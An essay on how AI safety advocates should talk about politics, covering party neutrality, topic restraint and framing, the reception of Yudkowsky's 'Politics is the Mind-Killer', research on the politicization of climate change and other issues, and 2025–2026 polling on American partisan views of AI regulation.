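# How AI safety advocates should talk about politics: neutrality, specific concerns and general audiences

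## What it means to be neutral about politics

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and forum writers who mainly worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Its members disagree about how likely this is. The staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, are among the most pessimistic. In *The Problem*, a public statement of their view, they write that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans) with anything like present methods. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Many senior researchers have endorsed a milder one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics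 and nuclear war.

AI safety advocates mostly want governments to act, and elected governments answer to voters. So at some point an advocate has to speak to the general public, at a town meeting or on local television, and decide what to say about politics and what to leave out. Colleagues will often tell her to stay neutral, but "neutral" can mean at least three things here, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

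### Party, topic and framing

Party neutrality means that the advocate does not endorse or attack a political party, or let the public identify her with one. Topic restraint means that she does not publicly discuss political issues unrelated to AI, whatever her private views. Universal framing means that she presents the danger from AI by appealing to values nearly everyone shares, such as wanting one's family to stay alive, and makes no special appeal to any one group.

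An invented speaker shows how far apart these are. Ruth works for a small AI safety group in Ohio.

Suppose Ruth, an AI safety advocate, is neutral between political parties but in no other way. She has never endorsed a candidate and has friends in both parties. But most evenings she posts about rent control and the Middle East, and when a union local invites her to speak, she talks about layoffs and hardly mentions extinction.

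Now suppose she keeps only topic restraint. She has never voiced an opinion on anything except AI, but she knocks on doors for the Democrat in her district who wants to license AI developers. Her standard talk is written for parents and is about chatbots that befriend children.

Or she keeps only the universal framing. In every talk, she argues that AI could kill everyone in the room, whatever else they believe. But she gives these talks at Republican fundraisers, which she attends regularly, and she posts mainly about immigration on social media.

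A colleague who values neutrality could object to Ruth in all three versions, but for a different reason each time. Real advocates combine the three kinds of neutrality. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay from July 2026, mainly argues for topic restraint, because off-topic opinions use up credibility the whole movement shares. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", which includes everything from housing policy to feminism, and argues that safety advocates should do only the load-bearing kind. It is a little less strict about parties, arguing that organizations should endorse nobody, except perhaps where the endorsement is about AI safety. The author also doubts that universal framing is enough on its own, and wants a message that gives each political side its own reason to care.

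That last request is for a concern-specific message, one that builds on a worry a particular audience already has, such as jobs, children or data centers. It is the alternative to universal framing. Listeners don't have to accept anything strange before they start paying attention, but the message reaches only some people. A talk about electricity bills near a planned data center will matter much more in that county than in a city three hundred miles away.

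Advocates can raise a specific concern, such as jobs lost to AI, and still stick to the topic of AI. But the line between AI and other topics is blurry. An advocate who starts with layoffs can easily end up arguing for a higher minimum wage, and one who starts with data centers can end up taking a position on energy policy. Raising a specific concern also doesn't commit an advocate to a party, although some concerns are closer to one party's usual themes than to the other's.

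### "Politics is the Mind-Killer" and its readers

The AI safety community was uneasy about politics before it began campaigning publicly, and members usually trace that unease to a short essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Yudkowsky warned readers who wanted to learn to reason well that politics is a terrible subject to practice on. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and much of the community grew up around his writing.

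His explanation is evolutionary. He argues that among early humans, being on the wrong side of a political dispute could get a person killed, and that people today still argue about the minimum wage with minds that evolved under those conditions. Once they know which side they are on, they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument for their side and attacking every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betraying an ally. A scientist who weighs evidence fairly at work may stop doing so when political parties have taken positions on the question.

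Yudkowsky takes his example from AI, where textbooks on nonmonotonic reasoning (in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion) used a standard puzzle: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky asks what the example was for, other than to distract students from the logic and make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He advises taking examples from outside contemporary politics where possible, and using something like Louis XVI and the French Revolution when the point is itself political.

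He also wrote, "I’m not saying that I think we should be apolitical," and he did not ask readers to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He thought a writer should discuss a campaign to ban evolution from schools if that is the subject, but should not blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are at fault. Taken literally, his advice is about illustrations and cheap shots. It does not forbid campaigning or lobbying, and it does not address television appearances.

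Many readers took more from Yudkowsky's essay than he had argued. In *What topics are appropriate for LessWrong*, a discussion on the forum that now hosts the essay, one user mentions having criticized others for violating "the LessWrong politics taboo", as if everyone would know what it was. Another forum post, *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, records that the phrase also reached newspapers, where the columnist Gene Healy quoted it to support the claim that politics makes people worse. Yudkowsky had not made that general case against politics.

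Andrew Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021) tried to explain how the narrow advice could have had the wide effect. Critch, an AI safety researcher, counted 32 well-rated LessWrong posts that cite the essay. He granted that it does not tell anyone to avoid thinking about politics, but it opens with the claim that people "go funny in the head" on the subject. He suggested that readers who doubt they can stay sane may keep away from politics, get no practice at thinking or speaking clearly about it, and so get worse at it. Over the years, the community then fills up with people who dislike the subject. Critch labels this part of his argument observation and speculation, and his direct evidence is slight. At least five people he respects had told him they find it hard to think about topics on which they disagree with friends or co-workers.

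Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputed part of this in the comments. In his experience, people cite the essay mostly to argue against doing politics, and much less to argue against thinking about it. He also said his own reluctance to fight over who holds power was deliberate, because he would rather look for outcomes that benefit everyone. If he is right, the norm is less accidental than Critch suggests. But both agree that the community does little to shift the balance of power.

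Critch also recalls that for a time influential members avoided asking in public whose values a powerful AI would serve. They feared that companies and heads of state would hear the question and start competing to make the AI serve theirs. Critch thinks this made some sense while the Singularity Institute accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI. He argues that once companies and governments were openly competing anyway, keeping quiet on a forum did nothing to prevent that competition.

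### What the forums allow

Both of the community's main forums have rules that limit how many people see a political post without banning it. Raemon (2021) describes LessWrong's practice in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*. Members should first read thirteen essays, with Yudkowsky's at the top of the list, and take extra care to be charitable. Moderators do not promote news-driven posts to the front page, and since these cover much of mainstream politics, usually only longtime readers see them. New users who arrive to argue about the latest political story should write about other topics until they know the site better. The moderators have relaxed somewhat over the years, but a political post still needs to be fairly timeless and nonpartisan to reach the front page.

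The moderators had explained their reasons before the 2020 presidential election, in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*. They wrote that if a forum becomes a place for politics, people who came for something else will leave or face harassment. They wanted to make public life saner, but did not consider presidential politics a battle worth picking.

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members work on AI safety. The forum's policy is to put posts for or against a candidate in a "Personal Blog" category. These posts stay on the author's profile and in the full list of posts, but users with default settings do not see them on the front page. The same policy applies to posts on issues only loosely connected to the movement's main causes, but a post about AI regulation can appear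 on the front page.

Some members object to the Forum's policy on political discussion. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, a November 2024 exchange, a writer asked why this community, of all communities, could not discuss an election reasonably. JP Addison, a moderator, replied on election day by quoting the policy's rationale that partisan discussion polarizes forums, consumes attention and leads to heated arguments. A user called lilly answered that many other subjects on the Forum have the same effects. She has a point, and it suggests that the policy is best understood as a way to ration attention.

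None of this helps Ruth decide what to say in Ohio. Moderators write rules for people who have chosen to join a discussion and have ideally read the same essays, and they can make a post less prominent. Television viewers haven't agreed to any rules or read those essays, and no moderator can make an interview less prominent. The rules also apply only on the site. A researcher who never writes about politics on LessWrong can still post about zoning all day on Twitter, and the July 2026 essay criticizes leading figures for that habit.

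Ruth's subject is different as well. Yudkowsky could tell a teacher of logic to swap Nixon for Louis XVI because the politics was incidental to the lesson. An advocate who wants export controls on chips, or legal liability for AI companies, has no apolitical example to swap in, so she falls under his exception for topics that really are political. His remark that some readers may be Republicans still applies, since needless offence can lose an outside audience too. Advocates would have to test which remarks do this and how much of the audience they lose, because an essay on how to teach reasoning is not evidence of either.

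### From experts to the public

For a long time the community had little reason to worry about this. In the mid-2010s MIRI built itself as a research institute rather than the center of a movement, and its supporters' opponents were mostly other technical people. Critch gives the example of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Persuading people like Ng took technical arguments, so the community didn't need to work out how to talk to groups such as union locals.

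That changed in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky made his case in *Time* magazine that spring, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from AI companies, and some advocates concluded that even a moderate proposal needs public support. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

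By 2026, critics complained that the AI safety community had gone public too timidly or in the wrong order. Gabriel Alfour, who designed a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to take extinction risk directly to institutions, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of it. In his view, most AI policy organizations act as if persuasion were the hard part, so they worry about respectability when they could just tell people about the risk. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer after an attack that AI safety insiders condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated, suggests that a technical community sounded the alarm before it built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

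### Belief, action and law

Alfour and the *Transformer* writer want different results, and it matters which one an advocate wants. She may want listeners to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. She may want them to be willing to call a representative, join a march or change their vote, or she may want laws passed.

Message tests, which show people different messages and compare their reactions, mostly measure what people say they believe or support just after reading. Turnout at a protest is a better guide to willingness to act. Election spending and its results help show who will write the laws, but even majority support among legislators may not produce a law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, for example, but the governor vetoed it.

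The outcomes can also conflict. Suppose Ruth's talk to the parents' group goes well, two hundred of them phone the statehouse, and Ohio passes a law on chatbots for minors. Perhaps nobody in the room thinks extinction is any more likely than before. Whether she should count the talk as a success depends on whether the law, or the habit of regulating AI companies, also helps address the systems she fears most. A speaker who sticks to universal framing could instead convince her audience without getting anyone to phone.

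## How a technical issue becomes a party issue

If Ohio passed a chatbot law after Ruth's talk with support from only one party, the law might not outlast that party's majority. Many advocates fear that AI will become a partisan issue like climate change in the United States, where a person's party now predicts fairly well whether they think the problem is serious. Political scientists call this process politicization, and much of the argument for neutrality is that it might prevent it.

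An issue usually starts in what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a closed subsystem, a small set of agencies, legislative committees and interest groups that treat the subject as technical and change the rules a little at a time. According to their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), such groups handle most policy most of the time. Occasionally a subject moves into the wider political arena, where party leaders, journalists and voters fight over it, and policy can then change suddenly and by a lot. The cause may be a disaster, a scandal or a campaign that gives the subject a new moral meaning.

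This can also lead to stricter regulation, though AI safety advocates tend to read it as a warning. In one of the book's main cases, civilian nuclear power, a friendly circle of officials and utilities lost control of the subject in the 1970s, and the industry ended up under much stricter rules. An advocate who thinks AI needs modest technical standards has good reason to keep the issue in committee, but a treaty against superintelligence is unlikely to come from people who change the rules a little at a time.

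### From a hospital rule to a party line

Suppose a state board in Ohio has for years required companies to test medical AI before hospitals buy it. A dozen people understand the rule, and nobody knows how they vote. Then a system recommends the wrong doses for patients in Toledo, and the story leads the local news for a week. The issue has gained salience, meaning that it is now on people's minds, whatever their opinion of it.

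The board proposes to extend testing to every AI product sold in the state. This threatens companies that had never heard of the board, so they hire lobbyists. The Republican governor says the proposal will send jobs to Texas, while his Democratic challenger puts the Toledo patients in her advertisements. Both have now sent party cues, signals that supporters and opponents use to decide which side to take.

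Most voters have no opinion about product testing and little time to form one, so many adopt their party's. Some Republicans who never listen to the governor still turn against testing because they keep hearing about it from a Democrat they dislike. A year later, a Republican legislator who privately likes the rule votes against it because he is worried about his primary.

Issues can go through these steps in a different order or stop partway. Most research on the later steps, where voters respond to politicians, is about climate change.

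### Following leaders and recoiling from opponents

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) treats cue-taking as a shortcut. Most people cannot judge climate science for themselves, so they rely on signals from a party or news outlet they already prefer, often without checking whether the signals are accurate.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, separated this from a general distrust of science by comparing American conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, on which scientists also agree. Conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubt about evolution. If the news had taught conservatives to distrust scientists in general, both kinds of doubt should have grown. Tesler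 also used changes over time, differences between countries and an experiment to show that opinion on warming responds strongly to ideological cues.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give more weight to Democrats' role in spreading climate skepticism than to the oil companies and conservative think tanks often blamed for manufacturing doubt. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes, including cues from each party's politicians. Skepticism moved with these party cues, especially those from Democrats, and did so among Republican voters too. They also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They concluded that Republicans had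 partly been reacting against the other side.

An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, makes the same point more bluntly. It argues that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians who repelled them and whose party and ideology they opposed.

The poll series alone would not establish this. Democrats talk about climate most when they are trying to pass a bill, which is also when coal and oil companies fight hardest, so the two influences are hard to separate. The experiment helps because the researchers controlled which cues people saw, but its participants were people who do small tasks on Amazon, and they are not a cross-section of the country. A backlash against Democrats and an industry campaign could both have contributed, and each probably strengthened the other.

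Politicians don't entirely choose when to speak. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches on the floor of Congress between 1996 and 2015, shows that members adapted what they said about climate to news stories and outside events. Advocates therefore can't fully control the timing of a public argument, because it also depends on events such as hurricanes or, in the case of AI, on what the systems do.

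### When the remedy makes people doubt the problem

People may also deny a problem because they dislike its usual solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In the best-known experiment, which Duke Today described in *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then evaluated a policy response that emphasized a carbon tax or other regulation, and others evaluated one that emphasized the free market, for example through green technology.

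Both versions contained the same forecast, but only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the market. Democrats' beliefs did not differ between the two versions.

Campbell and Kay also found the effect on the left, in an experiment about violent home break-ins. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

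These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Because participants were split by party and by remedy, each percentage may reflect the answers of only a few dozen Republicans. The 33-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but its size could well differ in another sample, and the researchers called for larger samples.

The result is awkward for an AI safety advocate because when she mentions the danger, somebody usually asks what she wants done. Republicans who hear "licensing" or "treaty" in her answer might start to doubt the danger. This is a guess, since Campbell and Kay studied climate and crime rather than AI, but the mechanism is not specific to those topics.

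### Ozone, guns and climate

Some dangers stay out of party politics. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, and its interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. But the United States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Senate approved it unanimously the next year.

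The evidence helped, because British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and people could see the damage on a map instead of relying on a forecast. Only a few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest American producer, could expect to sell the substitutes, and consumers hardly had to change anything.

Climate change was harder in each of these respects. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, and coal companies had nothing equally profitable to switch to. The effects came slowly. Republicans already opposed the obvious remedies, taxes and regulation, so Campbell and Kay's result would predict Republican resistance even if no Democrat had ever spoken about climate change.

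On American gun control, by contrast, an interest group moved first and party leaders took sides afterwards. Until the late 1970s, officials and experts mostly discussed gun control as a matter of crime and public safety. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members revolted against leaders who wanted to concentrate on hunting, conservation and marksmanship. The organization turned to defending the right to bear arms, and gun ownership became part of a political identity. State laws have since moved in both directions, with some states letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts take guns from people who seem dangerous.

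Supporters of both parties still agree on some gun laws, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. But a bill can fail even when most voters in both parties support it. In 2013, a bill to require wider background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed, though roughly nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favored such checks. Popular AI regulation could fail in the same way.

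No single difference seems to explain all three outcomes. The cost of the remedy is probably the best explanation for ozone and climate, because it also accounts for how the companies behaved. It explains much less about guns, since a background check takes most buyers a few minutes. The objections there had more to do with identity and with where a small rule might lead. Ozone and climate also differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the visible hole or DuPont's substitutes mattered.

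Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, just as only a few made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But unlike DuPont, the AI companies would have no substitute to sell if governments told them to stop. AI also has no equivalent of the gun owners' movement so far, although many people now use AI daily and may come to resent limits on it.

### Did polarization stall climate policy?

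Advocates often say that polarization blocked American climate policy and would do the same to AI safety. Some forum writers dispute this. They point out that climate is much less of a party issue in most countries, and that those countries have had trouble cutting emissions too. They conclude that other obstacles must be larger. They also object to explaining a worldwide problem through the quirks of American politics.

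The history partly supports them. In July 1997, when Republican and Democratic voters still had fairly similar views on warming, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Party conflict can't explain a unanimous vote. Senators from both parties were worried about costs and foreign competition. American emissions later fell largely because gas displaced coal and renewable power became cheap.

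Polarization still affected which laws Congress could pass and how long they lasted. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early, and it is hard to build power plants around a policy that changes with each new majority.

So polarization probably delayed American climate policy and made it less stable, though cheap clean technology cut some emissions anyway. AI safety may not get similar help from technology. Companies may make powerful systems safe even under a hostile Congress if doing so costs little. But if safety is expensive, or requires companies to leave some systems unbuilt, governments will have to require it, and a party committed to opposing such rules would do more harm than it did on climate.

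### Where Americans stand on AI

Democrats, independents and Republicans are about equally likely to see some risk in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin report, describes an online survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. In it, 85.2% of Democrats, 86.8% of independents and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. "Somewhat" is a low bar, but the parties were also within two points of each other in the share who gave one of the two strongest answers.

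Other pollsters asked about government and particular harms, and found larger differences. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, mostly the same people, in June and July. Fox News's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reported in May on a survey of 1,002 registered voters. Pollsters also ran three political surveys in the months before the November elections. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and described the survey in The Conversation. The Los Angeles Times's *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans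 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

| Opinion | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Oct. 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1 | Eom and colleagues |
| Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News |
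| Opposes new data centers in own area | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is bad for society | Oct. 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | Oct. 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Opposes data centers in own community | Aug. 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 | The Conversation |
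| AI is developing too fast | Oct. 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 | Los Angeles Times |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | Oct. 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The gap is widest on the only question that names politicians, which is unsurprising because partisans prefer their own candidate on nearly everything. Annenberg asked the same question about eight policy areas, and the gap was narrowest on AI regulation. On AI, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with only 6 or 7% on immigration. In the October AP-NORC poll, too, few people thought either party had an advantage on AI.

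The question about "too little" regulation is also political, because a Republican who answers yes is criticizing a government that her own party runs. When researchers at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about specific rules in summer 2025, the gap disappeared. RCR Wireless News reported in *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the government to certify AI systems, and that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported audits.

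*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a modest gap in support for "strict" regulation in April 2025, with 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favor. Party had no significant effect after adjusting for ideology and demographics, but ideology and party overlap so much that this adjustment may hide part of any party effect.

The parties do divide over international coordination on AI regulation, which many AI safety advocates care about a great deal. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act on its own. If solution aversion applies to AI, a treaty is a likely place for it to start.

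### Is the gap growing?

Whether the parties are moving apart on AI depends on the question asked. In a ranking of corporate reputations reported by The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024. Two years later, Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, and Republicans thought better of them than before. Over roughly the same period, the Pew Research Center found the two parties equally concerned about AI in daily life for the first time, as Mahoning Matters reported in *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*. The Pew respondents still disagreed by party about whether to trust the United States to regulate AI.

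A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026 found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. So people's expectations about their own lives still influence their opinions alongside party, and by that measure AI has not become as partisan an issue as climate change.

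But politicians have started to send cues. In December 2025 campaigners were still pressing Democratic leaders to fight Republicans over preemption, a federal law to override state laws on AI. Common Dreams reported in *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position because the question hadn't reached the leadership. By autumn 2026 Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and Democratic-aligned groups had spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers.

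That last figure comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which also used a scorecard rating every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The close averages suggest that neither party had yet settled on a position on AI safety, though similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement within each party.

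Data centers are therefore the best available test of whether voters follow their leaders on AI, and Republican voters mostly didn't. Trump's administration promoted AI throughout the period between the two Annenberg surveys, yet opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Trump made his bluntest remarks in August, after the second survey had ended, when he said that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". The Conversation's survey that month still found 52% of Republicans opposed.

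The likely reason is that people can judge a data center for themselves. They know what they pay for electricity and whether they want a large building behind the school. They can't judge extinction risk from their own experience, so it looks much more like climate science, where voters relied on politicians to form their views. Bipartisan anger about data centers is therefore weak evidence that concern about extinction would survive a hostile president.

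These surveys can't settle that, because none of them varies who endorses a policy. An experiment like Merkley and Stecula's could, if the researchers told some respondents that Trump backed an AI safety bill and others that leading Democrats did.

Opinion outside the United States gives some reason to think the split isn't built into the subject. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Left–right ideology did not predict whether people wanted AI regulation. The survey also asked respondents to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they favored safety or innovation and in who would be in charge. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, and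 ideology made no difference to this either, although how risky they thought AI was did.

Ideology alone does not seem to lead a left-wing German and a right-wing Brazilian to opposite opinions on AI regulation. Ideology isn't the same as party, and people in China can't vote for an opposition, so the comparison with American party politics is imperfect. But if Americans do split by party, their politicians will probably have helped cause it.

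### Passing laws quietly

Some forum writers think advocates can do little to keep AI safety from becoming a party issue. They argue that every salient issue in the United States eventually becomes partisan, because only two parties can win and candidates have to satisfy primary voters. One of them expects this to happen to AI safety by 2028. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a researcher also posts about other political issues, such as zoning. They think advocates should try to delay salience and pass laws while the issue gets little public attention. They call this working through "Secret Congress", a phrase Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used in 2021 for the bipartisan lawmaking that continues on subjects outside the headlines.

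Quiet lawmaking can work even on climate. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, by 85% over about fifteen years. It was a small part of a huge spending bill that Trump signed. But manufacturers wanted the law because they once again had substitutes to sell. Quiet lawmaking tends to go well when the affected companies agree, and AI safety advocates often want things that AI companies resist.

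The companies can use the same method. In 2025 congressional Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues report that observers widely saw this as a win for AI firms. State attorneys general, legislators and 17 Republican governors objected publicly, and the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1, so in this case publicity helped the people who wanted AI laws.

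The claim that salience must divide the parties also has at least one exception. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 more a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and attention to AI grew enormously. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap halved. National leaders hadn't yet said much about AI, so someone who thinks politicization is inevitable could fairly reply that the partisan cues hadn't arrived. But on that account the cues divide the parties, and salience only gives leaders an occasion to send them.

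By late 2026, nobody could have kept AI as a whole out of the news. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and in the May Fox News poll, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Both parties had just fought an election in which data centers were a major theme.

Advocates could still work quietly on narrower questions. Most people who worried about data centers were not thinking about the dangers that concern AI safety researchers. When The Conversation's researchers asked respondents to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to the government could probably still pass as part of a larger bill without much notice. It would need support from both parties, since Democrats had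 won Congress and Trump could veto what they passed.

A treaty to limit superintelligence would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators are unlikely to give those without a public argument first.

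## The case for leaving unrelated politics out

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a detailed case that advocates who argue publicly for a treaty should keep their opinions on other issues private. Readers on LessWrong raised most of the usual objections in the comments.

### The astronomer and the zoning posts

The essay begins with an astronomer who finds an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and raises money for an Asteroid Deflection Institute. Between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the threat can be if she has time for zoning, and they will start to see the asteroid as just another political cause.

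For anyone who thinks AI is the asteroid, the argument then goes roughly like this:

1. AI is the biggest danger of the century, so almost everything else an advocate cares about depends on surviving it.
2. Surviving it takes politics. Governments have to regulate computing power, control exports, make very rich companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals.
3. An opinion on any other subject drives away some people who disagree with it, and does nothing for AI safety.
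4. The whole movement pays for this, because advocates share one account of "credibility with people who don't already agree with us".
5. Opponents want to make AI safety a partisan issue, and unrelated opinions give them free ammunition.

The author concludes that advocates should do the politics their aims require "and not one take more". But the author also calls staying out of politics stupid. A movement that tried it would consist of people writing technical papers that nobody reads.

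The third step combines two effects. The astronomer loses viewers because she seems distracted, which could happen even with viewers who share her views on zoning, while a partisan loses viewers because they disagree with her. Disagreement is probably the larger effect, since the essay's own examples, such as immigration and the Middle East, are subjects people argue about. If distraction were the main problem, posts about gardening would do damage too, and I doubt they would make many people stop believing in an asteroid.

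The essay's main evidence is the history of climate activism. The author argues that by taking positions on many other causes, activists confirmed what the fossil fuel lobby had been telling skeptical Republicans, that climate was part of a left-wing package. But the cost of climate policies and cues from party leaders also drove Republicans away, and it is hard to tell how much the activists' other opinions added. Experiments on how political remarks affect a speaker's credibility are a more direct test.

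Climate change is another reason the author doubts universal framing. Few messages are more universal than saving the planet for one's children, but the issue still split the parties. On this view, bipartisan agreement is unstable, and advocates have to keep working to maintain it.

### Three rules and some related advice

The author proposes three rules. Organizations should behave like conventional think tanks, making almost no endorsements and taking official positions only on AI safety. Individuals should say less about their other causes the more public their role is, so an engineer who isn't interviewed has more freedom than the director of a campaign group. The movement should also cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

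The third rule is the author's answer to the weakness of universal framing. In the comments, the author names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who are seriously worried about AI, and points out that Trump called it "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. The author reasons that Republicans were in power, and an advocate who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait for a different government.

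This rule conflicts with the other two, because champions have unrelated politics. If Ruth appears at a press conference with Hawley, some viewers will assume she shares his views on abortion, even if she has kept quiet about it. It would help if an equally prominent Democrat appeared with them.

Max Winga, a former physicist who works on public messaging at ControlAI, makes a similar case in *You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer*. He distinguishes influencers, whose audience cares about them as people, from professionals, whose audience values their expertise. He then imagines a bitter national dispute over a species of Alpine worm. An AI expert who posts against the worms loses listeners who support them and probably changes nobody's mind. Worse, AI companies can use his post to discredit colleagues who have never mentioned worms.

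Winga's reply to a reader is a better argument for the shared account than the one in the second-cause essay. The reader had suggested that partisan experts on both sides might balance each other out, since anyone put off by one could still listen to another. Winga answered that an advocate is likely to be the first informed person most members of the public hear on the subject. They won't know of another expert who could balance her out.

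Winga's practical advice is also stricter. He suggests that advocates consider deleting old political posts, share their political opinions only with friends and on private accounts, and answer unrelated questions by saying the subject is outside their expertise. He makes exceptions for uncontroversial remarks, such as that technology generally does a lot of good, and for ordinary civic life, such as going to a city council meeting as a private citizen.

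Winga's real example is an event where the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton spoke with Senator Bernie Sanders. To show that an AI could do great harm just by talking, Hinton said that a person who wants to invade the Capitol only has to persuade others to do it. After a long pause, Sanders changed the subject. Winga thinks Sanders saw that the remark was hurting Hinton's credibility, even though Sanders probably agreed with it. The pause is weak evidence of this. Still, Hinton could have made the same point with Mark Antony's speech over Caesar's body, which is the kind of substitution Yudkowsky recommended in 2007.

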